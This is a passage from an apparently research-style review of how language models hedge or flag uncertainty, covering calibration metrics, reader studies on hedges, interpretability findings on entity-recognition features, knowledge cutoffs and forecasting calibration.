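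Dated claims need separate treatment. The sentence "Maduro was president as of September 2024" contains no hedging word, so a program trained on hedges would probably give it a high confidence score. That score is right for September 2024 but too high for a claim about today. The tester can score the two claims separately or ask readers how likely he is to still be president.

A model might also use hedges consistently but in its own way. To check this, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* averages the model's own confidence over all the sentences in which it uses a given hedge, and treats the absence of a hedge as another category. If "perhaps" always went with high confidence, readers could still use it to judge the model's confidence, but they would first have to learn how the model uses the word. The method excludes hedges that appear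 fewer than ten times, because an average of a few sentences is unreliable.

### Estimating the model's own confidence

The same paper estimates a model's confidence by asking it the question again and having another model check each new reply for contradictions:

confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting replies / number of repeats).

If 5 of 20 repeats contradict the original answer, the confidence is 75%. With only 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the estimate can separate firm answers from shaky ones but not 70% confidence from 80%.

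The tester should use the temperature that customers will get. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so all its answers look certain. The tester should also count abstentions separately. "I don't know" doesn't contradict anything, so a model that answered once and declined 20 times could get a confidence of 1 under a literal reading of the formula.

Asking 500 questions once and then repeating each one 20 times produces 10,500 replies. A method that needs fewer replies uses the probabilities the model assigns to words. The tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability of "true". But many companies don't give outsiders these probabilities. The service that Sadi and colleagues used left the field for them empty on every call.

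Neither method can detect that a fact has gone out of date.

### Three scores and what they miss

Expected calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into groups by the confidence their wording conveys, then calculates

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|.

Suppose that, of 100 answers, 60 express 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, and 40 express 50% confidence and are right 50% of the time. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, where 0 is a perfect score. The formula measures the size of each gap but not its direction, so an overcautious assistant can get the same score as an overconfident one. An assistant can also score 0 by expressing the same confidence in every answer, like the 60% described earlier.

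AUROC measures discrimination, here the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one. Ties count as half. A flag that is either present or absent produces many ties, and the calculation simplifies to

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of right answers unflagged − share of wrong answers unflagged) / 2.

This score depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. If an assistant states 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one, it scores a perfect 1, although readers would believe both.

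Tao and colleagues count an abstention as zero confidence when they calculate AUROC but leave it out of the calibration error. That's reasonable, but a model could then lower its calibration error by declining every hard question, so the tester should always also report the share of questions the model answered.

The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between how firmly a model words its answers and how confident it is in them. A model that ignores its own doubt can still score high if it is confident in most of its answers. Suppose a model never hedges, and its confidence is 1 on 90 answers and 0.2 on the other ten. The simple average gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Averaging the score within each confidence level first, and then across the two levels, gives (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, which reflects the model's failure to hedge the ten answers it doubts.

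Faithfulness is also a poor measure for facts that may have changed, because a model that always gives the same old name loses points for adding a useful warning that the name may be out of date.

### When the flag follows the date

The scores can mislead if the tester calculates them for all the questions together. In this invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions about events before its cutoff and 100 about events after it. Some of its answers about the later events are right by luck or because nothing has changed. The tester calculates the calibration error by assuming that readers give a hedged answer a 27% chance of being right and an unhedged one a 74% chance.

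| Questions | Hedged answers right | Unhedged answers right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 24 of 90 (27%) | 81 of 110 (74%) | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Before the cutoff | 8 of 10 (80%) | 77 of 90 (86%) | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| After the cutoff | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0.50 | 0.16 |

After the cutoff, hedged and unhedged answers are both right 20% of the time. Before it, their accuracy differs by only six points. The top row still looks excellent, with almost perfect calibration and an AUROC within the range of published values for realistic factual questions.

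The good result in the top row comes from combining easy questions about events before the cutoff with much harder ones about events after it. The assistant hedges 10% of its answers to the first group and 80% to the second. A program that ignored the answers and added hedges at random at those rates would produce nearly the same table, so the flag depends on the date and not on what the model knows.

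Such a flag still has some use, because it warns a reader who doesn't know the cutoff that the question may fall after it. However, it doesn't help anyone find the 20 right answers among the 100 later ones. If the assistant had hedged according to what it knew, most of those 20 would have been unhedged. For example, 14 of the 20 unhedged answers might have been right, compared with only 6 of the 80 hedged ones.

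The tester can't be sure that the two rates are equal, because there were only 20 unhedged answers after the cutoff. The margin of error on the difference is about 20 points either way, so the tester could have missed a modest link between hedges and accuracy. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions. The comparison is even weaker before the cutoff because it depends on ten hedged answers.

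The tester should report scores for each question set separately and compare famous events with obscure ones within each set. If a model's flags track its knowledge, it should hedge more on the obscure events in every period.

### Why a caveat on every answer carries no information

A flag helps a reader only if wrong answers are more likely to have it than right ones:

odds of an error given the flag = odds before × P(flag | wrong) / P(flag | right).

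If every answer has the same caveat, the probability of a caveat is 1 for both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't change the odds of an error. In the example, the hedges after the cutoff don't change the odds either, even though some answers don't have one. The assistant hedged 64 of the 80 wrong answers and 16 of the 20 right ones, which is 80% of each, so the odds of an error are 4 to 1 with or without a hedge.

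By contrast, under the earlier prompt, which limited flags to specified kinds of doubt, the assistant flagged 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so the odds that a flagged answer was wrong were seven times the odds for all answers.

New users can still learn something from a general caveat, such as that the assistant has a cutoff. They could learn this from a notice on the product's first screen, without a caveat in every reply. Repeated caveats may also make people more cautious overall, but they will be as cautious about right answers as about wrong ones.

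### How readers respond to hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested that kind of general caution with 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were correct. In two of the groups, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the AI's answers.

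| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Gave a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge significantly reduced agreement with the AI and improved accuracy. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. Even with hedges, the groups that saw the AI's answers did no better than the group that didn't see them, which isn't surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

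Random hedges can't show which answers are wrong, so they must have helped by making people more careful. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a first-person hedge were right 52.0% of the time, compared with 43.6% without a hedge. When the AI was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If those effects stayed the same for a better AI, random hedges would do more harm than good once it was right more than about 74% of the time (8.4/(8.4 + 3.0)). The threshold is rough because the estimates are exploratory, but it suggests that general caution is more useful when an assistant is less accurate.

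People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, with an average score of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for those who saw none.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". "I'm fairly sure it's" got 68%, more than "pretty sure", though the figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Developers who want a mild warning may find that readers treat "I'm not sure" as a strong one.

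*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60 and usually overestimated the models' accuracy. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about reliability that the models' wording didn't convey.

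Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Giving an assistant a persona often makes its replies longer, so a developer comparing two prompts should check whether readers trust one prompt's replies more only because they are longer.

The researchers also had the models write versions that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. They analysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This analysis reused existing judgements, so it doesn't show how people would respond to an assistant that always matched its wording to its confidence.

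Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model. Steyvers and colleagues explain that people could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. People in Kim's experiment could look things up, which may be why hedges improved their accuracy. Flagging a claim about a recent event will probably help more if the assistant also says where to check it.

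### Flags in the right and wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows the value of well-placed flags most clearly. In its puzzle task, a person described a piece and an AI chose one to match. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked whether the AI had picked the right piece. With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong choices and did no better than chance at telling right choices from wrong ones (AUC 0.50).

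In another version, the messages described the chosen piece precisely, and the researchers added a hedge only where they knew the choice was wrong. People accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones. Some of the improvement came from the better descriptions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the hedges. The researchers also tried placing hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors. People deferred to those hedges but made no better decisions.

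In Kim's study, the group that saw first-person hedges was more accurate overall than the group that saw none. Within the groups that saw hedges, people weren't significantly more accurate on hedged answers than on unhedged ones. Poelitz and colleagues describe the study as finding that hedges reduced reliance without improving accuracy, which is true only of the second comparison.

Marking small details as uncertain can also have unwanted effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), uncertainty cues on individual words made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make them better at finding errors, perhaps because they assumed the unmarked words were reliable. Cues about the relations between claims led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches. Flags on single names or figures could still be useful because they show readers exactly what to check, but developers should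 test whether readers check those details.

Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) agreed with wrong answers from a warm chatbot more than with those from a neutral one. Test readers should therefore see the answers in the persona and layout that customers will get. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none, so testers who look only at the average can miss two groups that need different help.

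### Running the reader test

To see whether an assistant's flags help, the developer can show readers four versions of the answers from the first part of the test.

| Version of the answers | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No flags | How well readers judge the answers alone |
| The assistant's own flags | The effect of the real product |
| The same number of flags, moved to random answers | The effect of general caution |
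| Flags on the wrong answers only | The most that accurate flags could achieve |

Each reader should see only one version and decide for each answer whether to accept it, reject it or look it up. If readers do better with the assistant's flags than with no flags, but no better than with random flags, the assistant's flags are only making them more careful.

The random version should keep the same number of flags in each question set. If the developer moved flags freely between old and recent events, the assistant's flags could beat the random ones just by following the date. In the example with 200 questions, the developer would place 10 hedges at random among the earlier answers and 80 among the later ones. Readers would probably do about as well with these random hedges as with the assistant's own.

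The developer also needs enough readers. To detect a difference of 10 percentage points when about half the decisions are correct, each version needs roughly

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 400

independent decisions for the usual 80% chance of finding it. Forty decisions from each of ten people wouldn't be enough, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. It would be better to recruit at least 100 people for each version and give them a varied set of answers. The results should show separately how often readers accepted right answers and wrong ones, since a flag that makes people reject both equally hasn't helped them choose.

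## What the experiments show: do flags follow knowledge or style?

An assistant that writes "I think it was 1934" may have only a weak memory of the date, or it may have learned that people write "I think" in answers of this kind. One reply can't show which is right, but the two explanations predict different behaviour over many replies. Researchers have looked for the difference in models' wording and activations.

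The argument that flags follow knowledge starts with pre-training. A model predicts text better if it can tell which names it has facts about, because familiar and unfamiliar names call for different continuations. If pre-training has already produced such a signal, post-training only has to connect it to phrases such as "I'm not sure", and the flags should also work on subjects that the post-training examples left out.

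The same text also gives reason to think that flags follow style, because people hedge to be polite to a superior, to avoid blame when they discuss medicine, or to follow academic convention. A model could learn where hedges usually appear and reproduce the pattern regardless of what it can recall. Post-training would then reinforce the phrasing that scored best.

| What the researcher changes | If flags follow knowledge | If flags follow style |
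|---|---|---|
| The listener, with the same questions | Flags stay on the doubtful answers | Flags move or multiply |
| Whether the model can recall the answer, within one subject | Flags follow the errors | Flags stay about the same |
| The model's internal signal for familiar names | Admissions of ignorance appear or disappear | Little changes |
| The date of an unfamiliar event | Flags stay about the same | Recent events get more flags |

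Both explanations can be partly true of the same model, so the experiments are mainly useful for showing how much each contributes.

### Do models hedge the answers they doubt?

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) put factual questions to three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured faithfulness, which here means how well the firmness of a model's wording matched how consistently it gave the same answer. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, and their scores were between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 baseline.

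With an instruction to hedge when uncertain, the best score rose to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on a set of questions about often obscure subjects. Adding worked examples to the instruction lowered the same model's score to 0.53 but raised GPT-4's from 0.58 to 0.63. Models hedged some answers that they gave every time, and stated others without hedging even though they kept changing them.

These results fit the style explanation well. However, the scores leave out questions that the models declined to answer, and the instruction raised the share of declined questions from 1% to 10%. If the models declined the questions they were least sure of, they were using some knowledge of their limits that the scores don't measure.

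In 2025, Tao and colleagues got more encouraging results from newer models. They asked the models SimpleQA questions with a plain prompt and with an instruction to hedge when uncertain, then measured how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

| Model | Hedges, plain prompt | Hedges, with instruction | Stated number |
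|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Claude's improvement is hard to explain by style alone. An instruction to hedge doesn't tell the model which of its answers are wrong, and adding hedges at random would not have raised the score. Claude must have had some information about its reliability that it didn't express under the plain prompt. Its hedges were good, although its stated numbers were useless. GPT-5 had such information too, since its stated numbers separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but its hedges reflected almost none of it.

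Claude may have scored above 0.5 just by hedging whenever a question contained a rare name, since models get such questions wrong more often. Yona, Geva and Matias warned about this shortcut in their 2026 paper. Tao and colleagues did not compare equally obscure questions, so their results can't rule it out.

The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tao and colleagues counted a declined question as an answer with zero confidence, so declining hard questions improved a model's score. This probably explains GPT-5 mini's 0.76 under the plain prompt, because OpenAI reported that a closely related model declined more than half of SimpleQA. On NQ-Open, an easier set based on ordinary search queries, GPT-5 mini scored only 0.54. The studies also used different measures, with one comparing a model's wording with its accuracy and the other comparing it with its consistency.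 If a model gives the same wrong answer every time and hedges it, the hedge improves its score on accuracy but lowers its score on consistency.

Tao and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to hedge. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 SimpleQA questions, used the amount of disagreement to assign one of five confidence levels, and trained the model on 8,000 answers worded to match. With a plain prompt, the model's AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.50 to 0.73. This supports the knowledge explanation, since none of the training questions came from NQ-Open and the model had to place its hedges on unfamiliar questions. The gain wasn't consistent across datasets, however. On the remaining SimpleQA questions, AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, below the 0.66 that the untrained model reached when told to hedge.

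Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's hedges also improved when it reasoned for about a thousand tokens before answering. In AbstentionBench, models trained to reason abstained less often than ordinary ones. These results don't necessarily conflict, because AbstentionBench compared differently trained models, while Tao and colleagues had one model reason for longer. Extra reasoning may help a model detect its uncertainty even if being trained to reason made it less likely to express it.

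### Does a hedge keep its meaning?

Hedges could still help readers if a model used each one consistently, even in its own way. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* with seven models and seven sets of questions, including law, medicine and school mathematics. For each hedge, they calculated how often answers containing it were right.

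These figures predicted accuracy on new questions from the same set with an average calibration error of about 8 percentage points. On a different set, the error was about 18 points, slightly worse than the error from asking the models for a number. The hedges' ranking by accuracy also changed between sets. If "fairly certain" went with more accurate answers than "likely" in one subject, it often didn't in another. The average rank correlation between sets was 0.21, where 1 would mean an identical order.

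The accuracy of hedged answers mostly rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the whole set, as it would if the model hedged at random. If a model added "fairly certain" to a random half of its answers, those answers would be right about as often as the rest, perhaps 90% of the time in an easy subject and 40% in a hard one.

But flags that follow knowledge can drift in the same way. Suppose a model hedges 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones in every subject. Its hedged answers will be wrong 64% of the time in a subject where it gets 20% of questions wrong, and 91% of the time in one where it gets 60% wrong. The hedge is equally good at picking out errors in both subjects, even though it signals a higher chance of error in the second. So we can't tell from drift between subjects whether hedges follow style.

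The comparison within each subject is more informative, and there the hedges had similar accuracy. Their accuracy typically varied by 14% to 24% of its average, so if the average was 75%, most hedges would be within 10 to 20 points of it. The models also rarely had a hedge that reliably marked a wrong answer. Only four of the 49 combinations of model and question set included a reasonably common hedge whose answers were right less than 10% of the time.

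*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* repeated the analysis in 2026 with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 question sets. It compared each hedge with the model's confidence on repeated runs rather than with its accuracy. The average error was again lower within a set (0.08 to 0.16) than between sets (0.12 to 0.29). However, the order of the hedges looked much steadier, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models.

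Most of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as a kind of hedge. Liu and colleagues had looked only at hedged answers. Unhedged answers tend to go with high confidence in every subject, so including them keeps the top of the ranking stable. Without them, Qwen3-32B's correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.86 to 0.39. The correlation for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in that comparison, didn't change. The newer study also used different models and measured confidence differently, so the treatment of unhedged answers may not explain the whole disagreement.

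For most of these models, whether the model hedged was more informative than which word it chose. A reader who treats "possibly" as much weaker than "probably" may be relying on a distinction the model doesn't make consistently. The wording of phrases that accompanied high confidence matched the model's confidence worst, and the researchers suggest that models use these phrases automatically. Phrases that accompanied low confidence seemed to reflect real doubt more often.

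The same study tested a prompt like those in MetaFaith, which had made models' wording match their confidence better, as human readers interpret that wording. The prompt made the model's confidence differ less from one hedge to another, with the relative spread falling from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt can therefore make an assistant's wording easier for people to interpret without making its hedges more distinct from one another.

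### Where the phrasing comes from

If hedges follow style, the training text should contain the patterns that models reproduce. Ulmer and colleagues counted hedges in several genres and found that their frequency differed widely. The expression "100%" was unusually frequent in newspapers, which often quote people who claim to be certain. They then ranked hedges by how often they appeared in the texts and by how often commercial models used them. The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.33 to 0.53, so roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all pairs of hedges were in the same order in both.

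The correlation between the models' hedges and the texts is weak evidence of copying. Words such as "probably" are common in most English, so any fluent writer's hedges would show some correlation. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the models had trained on those texts.

They also examined post-training, using samples from four collections of example conversations used to train assistants. In three of them, expressions that strengthen a claim outnumbered those that weaken it, although many expressions could do either. They also cite research on reward models, which score replies during preference training. These models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. A model trained on such scores would learn to drop hedges from doubtful and certain answers alike, which could explain why the models tested in 2024 never hedged unless told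 to.

The most direct evidence that flags follow style comes from an experiment by Ulmer and colleagues. They asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions while casting them in roles such as an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect facing an interrogator, or a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words or numbers but not both, or didn't express it at all. When addressing the monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms.

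The questions were the same, so the difference came from the social setting. More hedging in front of a monarch may be reasonable, since a person might also admit smaller doubts when a mistake would have serious consequences. But the link between hedges and errors also changed. Depending on the model and context, it ranged from a perfect match, with strong wording on right answers and weak wording on wrong ones, to the reverse. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are small and now old, so the size of the effect may differ in current assistants.

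*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares 150 essays written by people before ChatGPT's release with 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It calls wording "performed hesitancy" if it sounds uncertain but doesn't indicate how likely a claim is or what supports it. An example would be a remark that the whole matter is complex. The models' essays contained 11.4 such expressions per 100 sentences, about twice the rate in essays by experts (5.7) and by other writers (5.8). The models also left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 2.7% for experts.

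This is good evidence that models write in a hesitant style, if the labels are right. A language model did the labelling, and Bakhshi didn't formally check it against human readers. The prompt also asked the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty". The human writers had no such instruction. Bakhshi thinks the instruction reduced empty hesitancy, but it could equally have increased it.

The study also can't show whether the models knew what they were writing about. It counts phrases such as "some studies suggest" as genuine markers, so a model that invented the studies would get credit, while one that truly couldn't judge a question could lose credit for saying that the matter was complex. The results therefore describe how the essays sound but don't show whether hesitant sentences were more likely to be wrong.

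### Turning a known probability into words

A simpler possible cause of poor hedging is that a model estimates its confidence well but chooses the wrong words for it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models choose these words by giving them the probabilities. Each prompt listed 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

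GPT-5.4 did very well with phrases that express likelihood. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for keeping them in the right order, and it used the same phrase every time it was given the same input. Its phrases were also close to the probability ranges that experts assign to them, with an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for the other models tested against those ranges.

GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on the certainty of the prediction, and no model scored above 0.40. The models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving them the summary statistics instead of the list didn't help, so the researchers concluded that the models have trouble choosing the words.

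That conclusion is less secure than the likelihood result. The researchers controlled certainty with a number k, which acts like the number of observations behind a prediction, and varied it from 50 to 950. With the most likely value at 45%, the estimates in a list would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points at k = 50 and 1.6 points at k = 950. Someone could reasonably call both predictions fairly certain, but to score well, models had to use the whole range of phrases, down to "completely uncertain".

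The score also depended on how the researchers defined certainty. For the same k, estimates spread out less when the probability is near 0% or 100%. When the researchers scored the models on the spread visible in the list, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 and Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.33 to 0.54. The measure therefore caused part of the original failure, though both scores are still moderate.

The likelihood result matters more for an assistant's flags, because it shows that at least one recent model can match words to probabilities. If that model hedges its own answers badly, the cause is probably not a poor grasp of the word "likely". The experiment can't show how well the model estimates its own reliability, because the researchers supplied every number.

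### Signals of recognition inside the model

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of two Gemma 2 models for a signal that a model recognises a name. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got everything wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

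They then used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations into many simpler features:

activation ≈ Σ aⱼdⱼ + b,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is its strength, and b is a constant. Only a few features are active at once, which makes it easier to see what each one responds to. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. A single feature for unknown names responded to an invented athlete, a made-up city, the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

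The researchers next changed the features to see whether this affected the model's replies. They asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about entities it didn't know. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed that feature's direction from the model, refusals fell sharply. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented facts about a player called Wilson Brown, who doesn't exist. They used random features as a comparison.

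This strongly supports the knowledge explanation, at least for admissions of ignorance. The researchers found the features in the base model, before any assistant training, yet the same features affected refusals in the assistant. Post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to the words "I don't have that information".

The experiment is a limited guide to ordinary use. The intervention was about twice as large as the activations it changed, so the experiment shows what effect the signal can have, but not how much it usually contributes. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the two-billion-parameter model. Refusals are also all-or-nothing, so we can infer little from them about whether a model's use of "probably" depends on a similar signal.

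*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This can lead to a wrong answer when the model recognises a name but lacks the relevant fact. In one example, the model recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and credited him with a well-known paper he didn't write.

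In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) used essentially the same method as for persona vectors to find the direction in a model's activations that separates questions it answered with heavy hedging from questions it answered plainly. Adding this direction to the activations made three small models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction found with one set of trivia questions also worked on two others, so each model seems to have something like a general direction for how doubtful it sounds.

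They compared this control with the model's underlying uncertainty, which they measured by sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning. The measure is semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p(g) log p(g),

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. If every answer means the same thing, H is 0. If the answers divide evenly between two years, H is log 2, or about 0.69. The average correlation between this measure and the doubt in the wording was 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.28 in Mistral 7B. The wording had some connection with the model's uncertainty, but a loose one.

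The true connection may be somewhat closer. A model that replies "I don't know" on every run has a semantic entropy near 0, because all its replies mean the same thing, so it scores as certain. The correlation was only 0.05 on the question set where Llama refused most often (43%), compared with 0.59 on the set where it refused least often (5%). Refusals probably explain part of that difference.

Ji and colleagues then adjusted the hedging control to match the semantic entropy.

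| Average over three question sets | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers | 32.4% | 22.3% | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| Correct answers | 48.5% | 46.4% | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Refusals | 19.1% | 27.9% | 7.8% | 21.2% |
| Correlation of wording with uncertainty | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement came from refusals. In Llama, confident errors fell by about 10 percentage points, while hedged errors rose by only about 3. Refusals rose by almost 9 points, and correct answers fell by 2. The method reduces confident errors, but users often get no answer when a flagged guess might have been more useful.

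These experiments explain how a model can have useful information about its limits and still hedge badly. One set of features responds to familiar names, and a separate direction controls how doubtful the wording sounds. Training may connect them well or poorly. Later training can also weaken the model's information about its limits, as ordinary fine-tuning did in the SEAT experiments. Most of this work used models with two to nine billion parameters, so it can't show how strong the connection is in today's largest assistants.

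### Events after the cutoff

No published experiment appears to compare famous and obscure events on both sides of a model's cutoff to test whether its flags depend on what it knows or on the event's date.

Ferrando and colleagues tested models on 283 songs released after the models' cutoff. The features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and the features for known names less often. This suggests the signal extends to new releases, although they acknowledge that some titles may have been in the training text. They measured activations and didn't report whether the models flagged their answers about the songs.

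The refusal rates in LLMLagBench can't settle the question either. GPT-4o declined nearly every question about news after the last break in its scores. It might have done so because it didn't recognise the events or because it noticed that they were recent. Almost everything after the break was both recent and unknown to the model, so both explanations predict the same refusals.

A March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review, which Ulmer and colleagues describe, shows how rarely an assistant may flag uncertainty about news. Chatbots had to identify articles from extracts and give details such as the headline and date. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge had been on a wrong answer, about 89% of the wrong answers would have had none. But the task tested whether chatbots could find and cite articles, so it can't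 show how they treat the cutoff.

The research on names suggests that flags are most likely to fail on questions about new events in the lives of famous people, because a familiar name suppresses the model's response that it can't answer. Nicolás Maduro's name appeared in many articles before ChatGPT's cutoff, so this mechanism might have contributed to its confident denial in January 2026, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine that model's activations to find out. An unfamiliar name can trigger an admission of ignorance, so a question about a minister who first entered politics after the cutoff has a fair chance of getting one.

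Even a perfect memory signal wouldn't be enough for facts that may have changed, such as who is president, because the model also has to account for how much time has passed. An assistant should flag these facts based on the date, so a well-behaved assistant would also do what the style explanation predicts for recent events. A fair test would therefore include recent events that can't change, such as the winner of a final played shortly before the cutoff. If the model has learned who won and still hedges, it is wrongly hedging because of the date.

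Developers can run one version of this comparison without access to activations by asking about equally obscure people in equally recent news, half with famous names and half with new ones. If the assistant gets both halves equally wrong but flags the new names far more often, its flags depend on whether it recognizes the name, not on whether it knows about the event.

### Are models' forecasts calibrated?

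A model asked about last month's election without search is in much the same position as a forecaster, because it has background knowledge but no report of the result. Tests of forecasting therefore show whether models can assign sensible probabilities to things they can't know.

Testers have to make sure the answers aren't already in the training text, a problem that Paleka and colleagues examined. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoids it by using questions about events that haven't happened yet and scoring the forecasts later. In the results published with it, expert human forecasters did better than the best language model. Those models are two years old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

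Forecasting tests usually report the average squared error, or Brier score, where lower is better. A good score doesn't guarantee good calibration, because the score combines three things:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on how common the events are, so it is the same for every forecaster. In an invented example, three models forecast 100 events, of which 20 happen.

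| Forecasts | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for every event | Perfect | 0.160 |
| 90% for 25 events, of which 15 happen, and 1% for the other 75, of which 5 happen | Poor | 0.132 |
| 60% for those 25 events and about 7% for the other 75 | Perfect | 0.107 |

The second model scores better than the first, despite being badly overconfident, because it gives likely events higher probabilities than unlikely ones. Someone who saw only the scores might trust its 90% predictions too much, since those events happen only 60% of the time. Developers who want to use a model's probabilities as flags should check its calibration error separately.

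Even well-calibrated forecasts wouldn't show that the assistant hedges well in conversation. In a forecasting test, the request for a number signals that the answer is a prediction. A user who asks "Who won?" expects a fact, so the model has to detect without that signal that any answer would be a guess. Tao and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence and its hedges can differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5's stated confidence did this much better than its hedges, while Claude Sonnet 4's did it much worse than its hedges.

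If a model's numerical estimates are more reliable than its verbal ones, the developer could ask for the number first and choose the wording from it, so that the two agree. GPT-5.4 chose suitable phrases when given a list of probabilities, and ordinary software could do the same with a fixed table. The developer would still have to check the numbers on questions about recent events.
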